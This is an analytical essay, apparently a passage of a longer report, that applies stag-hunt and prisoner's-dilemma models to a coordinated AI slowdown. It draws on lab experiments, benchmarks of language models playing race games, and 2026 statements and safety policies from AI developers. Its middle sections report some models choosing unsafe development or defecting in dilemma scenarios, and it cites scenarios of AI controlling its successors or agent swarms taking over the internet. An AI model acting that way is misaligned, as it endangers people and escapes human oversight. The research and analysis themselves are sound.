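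Meta-analyses by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010), which pool the results of earlier studies, both find, though, that communication raises cooperation in social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting. Duffy and Feltovich also cite a survey of experiments in which talk helped subjects playing competing firms to collude. Those experiments are the closest laboratory parallel to companies agreeing to slow down.

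Researchers have suggested that talk may raise cooperation because people dislike lying or feel obliged to keep a promise. People may also use what others say to judge who is likely to cooperate, and then reciprocate. Charness suggests that personal contact strengthens the sense of obligation, because breaking an agreement may then feel more like violating a social norm. He ranks forms of communication from anonymous computer signals, through written messages and seeing or speaking to the other person, to meeting face to face. Balliet likewise found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation more than written messages did.

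AI companies make most of their pledges in essays, posts and policy documents, which are at the weaker end of Charness's scale. Chief executives might feel more bound by a pledge made in a private meeting, but that is also the kind of contact between competitors that antitrust lawyers worry about most.

The effect of group size depends on the game. Balliet found that communication raised cooperation more in larger groups, perhaps because they cooperate less without it, which leaves more room for improvement. In stag hunts with many players, larger groups have more trouble cooperating. The usual experiment is a weak-link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Charness cites Van Huyck and colleagues (1990), who found that small fixed groups settled on the best equilibrium and large groups did not.

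Talk helps players coordinate in a weak-link game, and in an experiment by Weber and colleagues (1999), which Charness describes, coordination improved as the fraction of players who spoke at the same time increased. But players may not choose to pay for communication. Blume and colleagues describe a study by Fehr (2011) in which two groups of three were about to merge. The players rarely voted to pay for communication, and the merged groups failed to coordinate.

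If one racing company is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five American AI developers are in a game much like this one. One company's pledge would then do less than its effect on any single rival suggests, because the slowdown fails if even one of the others keeps racing.

### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. When defecting gains a player 10 or 20 cents, a mild reluctance to lie or a wish to return a favour can outweigh the gain. The experiments give no evidence that these feelings would outweigh a technical lead worth billions, especially for executives who answer to investors. So the rise in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is the laboratory result least likely to carry over to AI companies. The rise in the stag hunt is more likely to carry over, because a player in that game who expects to be believed earns more by keeping its word.

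Other differences from real companies probably make the laboratory results too pessimistic. The players were anonymous and met new partners in each round, so they had little reputation to protect. Charness points out that reputation could make cooperation easier outside the laboratory.

The subjects also knew the exact payoffs, including their partners', and saw the outcome within minutes. An AI company doesn't know whether its rivals prefer a joint slowdown to a lead, and may not find out for months whether they have kept their word. The experiments therefore show how talk affects players who know which game they are in, but they don't show which game the companies are in.

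### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied a game designed to resemble the AI industry. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, both companies chose between Safe development, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

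The company that was ahead at the end won £2, or £1 if the two tied. The winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

A single round is a deadlock, but the risk accumulated over the whole race can change which game the players are in. Suppose each player either always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. The table gives the average payoffs, in the experiment's own currency, for a race of the expected length of nine rounds. It also gives the share of choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

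| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game over the whole race | Critical probability | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three treatments is in that range. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the race as a social dilemma in the 60 and 90 per cent treatments, because two players who always choose Safe do better than two who always choose Unsafe. If players can choose only between these two strategies, both treatments are stag hunts.

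Real players can choose Safe in some rounds and Unsafe in others, which restores some of the temptation to choose Unsafe. Against a rival that is always Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race by half a step. If the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so the player can expect a payoff of about 99 instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium once players can use more flexible strategies. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han consider is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, so two players who follow it never choose Unsafe.

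The participants responded to risk far less than this analysis implies. Unsafe choices were equally common when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. They had also predicted that participants' willingness to take gambles would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but it had no significant effect. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but the researchers added that treatment after seeing the first results.

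The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's choice. Controlling for the player's own previous choice and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player in a stag hunt would respond this way if they expected the rival to repeat their last choice. But people who like to reciprocate also respond this way in a prisoner's dilemma, as Duffy and Feltovich's subjects did, so the pattern does not show which game the players thought they were in.

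The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler model, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not significant. Being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices only in more complex models, and only when both players had just chosen Safe. Whether this association was significant depended on what else the model included. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and caution against reading them as cause and effect.

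The experiment also does not test pledges, because the players could see each other's moves but not send messages. Each player's risk fell only on that player, whereas the stag hunt in most models of the AI race comes from a catastrophe that everyone shares. The experiment does show that people playing competing companies often respond to a rival's risks by taking risks themselves, even when two cautious players would each earn several times more than two reckless ones.

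### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with seven language models and compared them with the human participants (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played 30 two-player races. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

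A model with an average close to the human one did not necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns, and people displayed all of them, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players, and two Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

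Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the game. They put 685 questions about the race to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when working out how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. When they gave it a card with the correct payoffs for the current round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even though the rules stayed the same. Larger models may understand the game better, but Pham and colleagues did not give the seven models this test.

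In 180 further races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), which matches the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But one sentence in the instructions, giving its company an executive near the top of a six-step scale of willingness to gamble, had a larger effect than position. It reversed the pattern, and GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

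### Language models in high-stakes dilemmas

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios, each structured as one of six simple games. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a list of AI risks compiled at MIT. It also checked them and was one of the models tested. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister chooses between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast accelerated.

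Each model played both sides of every scenario. On average, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent of the stag hunts, a smaller gap than would be expected from the difference between the games. The rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Both cooperate, prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
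| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. A player that considered only its payoffs would not do this. These models may have been responding to the moral tone of the stories. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave the models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time on average.

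A choice that depends this much on wording is poor evidence about what a company would do. A language model has no investors, customers or staff, and it loses nothing if it chooses badly. At most, these results show what a model might recommend to an executive who described the dilemma to it, and that the recommendation would depend on the model and the wording.

Cobben and colleagues also tested five additions to the scenario text meant to help six of the models cooperate: non-binding messages, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a mediator who privately recommends a choice to each player. Each raised the share of scenarios with the best joint outcome, by between 3 percentage points for binding contracts and 31 for the mediator. These figures average over all six games, so they do not show whether messages helped more in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas.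 In chicken, messages raised the rate of mutual defection, the worst outcome, from 6 to 26 per cent, because models that expected the other side to give way often defected.

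## What the developers' leaders and staff say they want

The subjects in the experiments knew their payoffs, but outsiders cannot see what an AI company would gain by racing ahead of rivals that had slowed down. The most direct evidence is what the company's leaders and staff say. In 2026 many leaders and staff at AI companies said AI development should go more slowly. A company could want that in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters what else each speaker implies about the payoffs.

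| Statement | Payoffs it implies | Games it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "We would all be better off slower" | R > P | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, harmony |
| "We can't afford to slow down alone" | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| "If the others slowed down, we would not race ahead" | R > T | Stag hunt, harmony |
| "We will slow down whatever the others do" | R > T and S > P | Harmony |
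| "We would rather race than all slow down" | P > R | Deadlock |

The first two statements alone are consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. To show which game the company is playing, the speaker has to say what it would do if its rivals had already slowed down.

Asking for a law also doesn't show which game a company is playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma wants a law that binds everyone because it prefers mutual cooperation (R) to mutual defection (P) and cannot get R without enforcement. In a stag hunt, a company may want the same law because it is unsure that its rivals will cooperate.

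Commentators often miss this distinction. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that received this assurance would still race if nothing enforced its own side of the bargain, so the problem Martin describes is closer to a stag hunt.

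### Amodei's claims about the payoffs

Anthropic's pledge in June to slow down if its rivals verifiably did implies that R exceeds T. Most of what its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in September concerns R and P. He thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A coordinated slowdown, he says, would provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is a reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, but it doesn't address whether a company would do better still by racing while the others slow down.

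Another of his remarks does bear on T. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports his comments on an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. If a country loses little by going somewhat slower than its rival, a country that cheats on the limit gains little.

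In the RAND model's terms, suppose the gain from racing is 16 and the expected loss from catastrophe is 10, which makes a full slowdown a prisoner's dilemma. If a modest slowdown cuts the gain from cheating to 4 but still prevents half of the loss, or 5, the game becomes a stag hunt with a critical probability of 80 per cent. If the gain from cheating and the loss prevented shrink in proportion, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei is therefore claiming that a small slowdown would make AI development much safer.

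His own account of self-improvement is a reason to doubt that the gain from cheating would stay small. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A country that broke the speed limit would benefit from that acceleration while its rival did not. Its small lead could then grow quickly, unlike a lead in missiles, because missiles do not help to build more missiles.

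Amodei was also writing about countries, and American companies are much closer to each other than the United States is to China. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks, the delay he calls "very substantial", is nearly half of a three-month gap but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. A slowdown that only slightly reduces the American lead over China could therefore remove much of the leading American company's lead over its domestic rivals, unless they slow down too.

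In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The first depends on what rivals do, but the other two would count against a pause even if every rival had stopped. This supports reading his view of a complete stop as a deadlock. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he attaches no condition about rivals. Taken literally, this means he would go from refusing a joint pause to pausing alone as his fear grew, with no stage at which he would pause only if rivals did. If there is a stag hunt, it is therefore over pacing rather than a complete stop.

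He also argues that some kinds of restraint leave a company better off. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and other companies copy it to avoid losing talent. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff raises S and penalises defectors, which would explain why Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. This is less likely to work for a long delay, because new recruits cannot replace the lost revenue and computing time.

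In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, and he wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and the race. Olle Häggström, a critic who wants the companies to stop, infers that Amodei won't go further without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, assuming six more generations of models before humans lose control. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also do little alone and ask for a law that does more, so an offer to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google did would be better evidence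 of a stag hunt.

### How Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. He replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Singh 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In July, according to Axios, he had told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". In both remarks he claimed that R exceeds P.

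His later remarks are more informative, though they are in tension with each other. He wrote that safety measures have significant costs, that pacing is worth them, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Read literally, this is a promise to hold to some standard whatever his American rivals do. But Mint's *2 Ways AI Could Go Very Wrong* reports that he also wants to move fast enough to stay competitive, on a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one person, company or country become dominant. He did not say whether his concern about dominance extends to OpenAI. If it does, T is lower for him than for a leader who wants to win outright.

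OpenAI has also proposed a way for companies to check on one another. In late November it published figures showing how its models' perplexity in pretraining, the first stage of training, had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures and suggested the measure as a basis for pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals that see each other's progress sooner can pace together more easily. A company that meant to race in secret would have little reason to propose this, unless it expected to learn more from its rivals than it revealed. The measure would miss improvements made after pretraining.

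Elon Musk's first reply was "Dario is right." He then added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would count as restraint to someone who worries about releases, but not to Amodei. It could also make pacing harder, because companies see their rivals' progress mainly through releases. They would have to guess how far ahead a rival was if it kept developing its best models without releasing them.

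Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Google's rivals cannot tell from his support for the general idea whether Google would hold back if they did. Martin lists OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Meta, as the companies whose leaders agreed with Amodei within a day.

### What the staff say

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July want the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is an option to slow down later, which is less than the title suggests and easier to support than a slowdown now. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted in early August that the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub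 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". If he is right, a company that raced ahead alone would not survive to enjoy its lead, so T would be far below R. Alex Zhao, another OpenAI signatory, worried that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as he thought it had in the Manhattan Project. Zhao's warning is about S and would hold even if nobody wanted to exploit a rival's restraint.

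Others objected by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The safety researcher Joe Benton had left two weeks earlier, saying that companies underinvested in safety. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, echoed Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Departures can also change a company's payoffs. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the risks of AI, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing staff who conclude that they are working for "the bad guys". Losing staff works like a penalty for breaking a promise, and a large enough loss could change which game the companies are playing.

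Not all employees are alarmed. An OpenAI employee, writing for himself in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, calls the debate over self-improvement "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified". He supports laws that would stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without real human oversight. But he fears that a broader campaign would treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous and ignore the costs to economic growth and national security. He would cooperate on a narrow limit but might prefer the race to a general slowdown. Gao and Zhao also work at OpenAI, so the company does not have a single view of R, T, P and S.

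### How much a leader would have to fear disaster

Estimates of the danger bear on T, since a lone racer faces the danger too. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game is a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe, q, exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a catastrophe. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Scott Alexander, a blogger who cites the survey in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), thinks the estimates would be higher now. In this model, a chief executive who put the chance at 10 per cent would be in a stag hunt only if catastrophe were more than nine times as bad as winning was good.

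The formula assumes that restraint removes the danger, which is true of a halt but not of pacing, because companies that pace still build the technology. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says that care can make the risk very small. Suppose that pacing by two equal rivals reduces the chance of catastrophe to q₀, and that a company racing alone is sure to win. R is then −q₀D, and racing ahead is unattractive only if (q − q₀)D exceeds (1 − q)W. The table shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the gain from winning, to meet this condition.

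| Chance of catastrophe from racing | If pacing removes the danger | If pacing halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 38 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 25% | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Two leaders who agree about the danger can therefore be in different games, because one expects less from pacing or values winning more. The value of winning, W, also depends on the rival. It excludes benefits that would come whichever company won, such as the cures for most major diseases that Amodei hopes AI will bring within five to ten years. Beating another American company brings profit and influence, but beating an authoritarian state is worth far more to someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that such states must not get there first. If D is 20 times the value of beating OpenAI but only 5 times the value of beating China, the switching points are about 5 and 17 per cent. Someone whose estimate is 10 per cent would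 then be in a stag hunt with OpenAI and a prisoner's dilemma with China.

D also depends on who gets hurt. Amodei's most concrete example of danger is a swarm of AI agents that could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that harm would fall on others, so it would deter the company responsible only as far as courts made it pay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. That would make racing more expensive for every company, even if none of them promised anything.

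### Racing by choice and racing from fear

Some people would rather race even if everyone could agree to stop. The pseudonymous forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would end the surge of investment that AI depends on, perhaps for a long time. For anyone who agrees, the game is a deadlock, and assurances that rivals will pause won't make them want to pause too. The argument is much weaker against a delay of a few months, which need not scare investors away.

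Another group would race only because others do. In November 2026, people argued over whether the companies and their staff should stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Alexander opposed this strategy. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander wants to leave room for the more careful companies to build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when a less careful rival is about to overtake them. Buterin thinks this amounts to racing to dominate.

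The two plans lead to the same conduct while rivals race, but would differ if the rivals stopped. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so he presumably ranks a joint stop above a solo lead. Someone who wants to dominate would see the rivals' pause as an opportunity to pull ahead. That difference separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can observe it while everyone is racing.

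In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving suggests a way for a company to show what it wants. He recommends that it stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. The company would lose ground by slowing down alone, but only for a while. Pausing first would work against a company that wanted its rivals to stop so that it could pull ahead.

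### Protecting the incumbents

Critics of the companies think the talk of danger serves the companies' profits. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern may be genuine but does not want the industry to police itself. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few laboratories in one country would set the standards and the speed limit under an antitrust waiver. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that rules only large companies can afford to follow would keep everyone else out.

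If these critics are right, the companies resemble a cartel. Each gains when all restrict output, but each gains more by cheating, so T exceeds R and an unenforced promise should fail. The companies would also have reason to ask for a law, since the government would then enforce the limits. But a slowdown that preserved the companies' ranking would suit the leader best, and it is less obvious why a company further behind would endorse it. Such a company might hope to catch up while the leader kept its promise.

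Alexander replies that AI experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that plotting to win customers by frightening them would be foolish. His first two points are good evidence that the leaders' fear is sincere. They are weaker evidence about R and T, because a sincerely frightened leader may still think the world would be safer with his own company in the lead.

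A company's private requests may be more revealing. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic circulated quietly. To halt the training of a model, the government would have to prove to a single federal court that the model posed an imminent risk, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also bar states from halting models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The draft suggests Anthropic doesn't want anyone else to be able to stop it easily. That fits Amodei's public rejection of a pause, and it isn't direct evidence that Anthropic would cheat on an agreed slowdown. But a company that needed assurance about its rivals would have some reason to want the government to be able to halt their training.

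### How much weight the statements can bear

Aumann's objection, that even a player who means to defect would promise to cooperate, applies most strongly to endorsements that carry no penalty if insincere, such as "Dario is right." It applies less to a company's statements to investors, because misleading them can bring legal penalties. According to the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches), Anthropic's prospectus warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. This supports the claim that restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage when others don't share it, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if they did.

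The people who make these statements may also not be the ones who decide. A chief executive who fears extinction can be in a stag hunt while the shareholders, who care mainly about profits, are in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week when the leaders called for a slowdown together. If the calls caused the fall, investors expected even a joint slowdown to cost them money. Anthropic's own shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced its six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Tech Trenches does not claim to know how much of the rise the announcement caused.

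Sincere endorsements from most of the companies might not be enough if one racer can cause the catastrophe, because each company must then be confident that every other will slow down. Musk's remark that research is unlikely to slow gives rivals little confidence in xAI, and Meta is missing from Martin's list. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch them. If so, xAI and Meta would matter less for a time.

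Governments can be holdouts too. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump was describing a contest with a large W, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. His rejection also affects the companies, because Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and will need the government's support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, but he was speaking of what his company could do by itself.

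## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Several frontier AI developers' safety policies, which set out how they test and guard their models, contain clauses about rivals. Such a clause can be more useful to a rival than an endorsement of slowing down, because it can state what the rival must do and what the company will do in return. Most of these clauses are either matching pledges, in which a company promises to restrain itself if its rivals do, or loosening clauses, in which it reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

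### What the companies wrote

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. According to Anthropic, that commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

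Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, as version 3.0, and dropped that promise. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, they are as follows.

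- **Anthropic is ahead.** If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the rivals are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it does.
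- **One rival does something better.** If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic calls a model highly capable once it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The two commitments that can require a delay therefore do not apply below a very high level of capability. Above that level, they do not cover the case where a competitor is close behind and at least one competitor is not demonstrably careful. Most people would call that a race, and it is the most likely case given Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider"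 pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic's policy also allows some loosening, because the company may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. If it makes this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

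OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, has a clause that lets the company loosen its requirements in response to a rival's release. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote when it announced the change, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

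Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It added that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That wording could support either form, since Google DeepMind did not say whether it would adopt stronger safeguards if others did or only drop its own if others did not.

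The oldest clause, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, fits neither form. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leader that believed this promise could slow down when it was close to AGI without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader qualified, and if two companies had such a clause, each might think itself the more careful and wait for the other to yield.

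### Matching and loosening in the two games

In the earlier stag hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, laboratory A pledges to match laboratory B and can see what B does before acting. If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing too and 3 by racing, so it keeps its word. B can work this out, so it slows down and gets 4 instead of the 2 it would get from a race. The pledge reassures B, although A would have acted the same way without it. It is useful because B can learn A's payoffs from it, if B believes it.

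If T is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once B has slowed down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its word, so it races and B gets 0. The pledge has then harmed B, which would have done better to ignore it. If a laboratory plans to exploit its rival, it gains by making a matching pledge, so B cannot tell from the wording alone which game it is in.

But a matching pledge needs less outside support than an unconditional one. In the prisoner's dilemma, k, the penalty for breaking a promise, must be above 2 for an unconditional promise to be worth keeping whatever the rival does. A matching pledge never requires a laboratory to slow down alone. If B moves first and A can see B's move, A keeps its word as long as k is above 1, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. B doesn't need to face a penalty, as long as it believes that A does.

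Rivals learn much less from a loosening clause than from a matching pledge. In both games P is larger than S, so any laboratory whose rival is racing does better by racing too, whether or not it has published a clause permitting it. A company in either game could therefore sincerely publish OpenAI's clause. A matching pledge bears on T and R, the payoffs that distinguish the games.

When companies interact repeatedly, a clause that lets one loosen its safeguards if a rival is careless can still work as a threat. If a rival knows OpenAI will respond to carelessness by loosening its own safeguards, it has a reason to be careful. But the threat is weak because OpenAI has promised not to raise the overall risk much and to stay more careful than the rival. The rival would lose some commercial advantage but face little extra danger.

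The same conditions limit how far two companies can lower their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and both companies start at 10. If a third company releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 4, each of the two may drop to just above 4. Neither can then use the other's drop as a reason to go lower, because the other is still more protective than the third company. If a fourth company does the same with safeguards at 2, both may drop again. The least careful company in the industry therefore sets the minimum for every company with a clause like this.

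A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's release gives it an excuse to defect when it already wants to relax them. With several rivals, such a release is likely. If each of four rivals has an independent 20 per cent chance of triggering the clause in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 59 per cent. The clause also harms careful rivals, which lose the benefit of OpenAI's safeguards when another company misbehaves.

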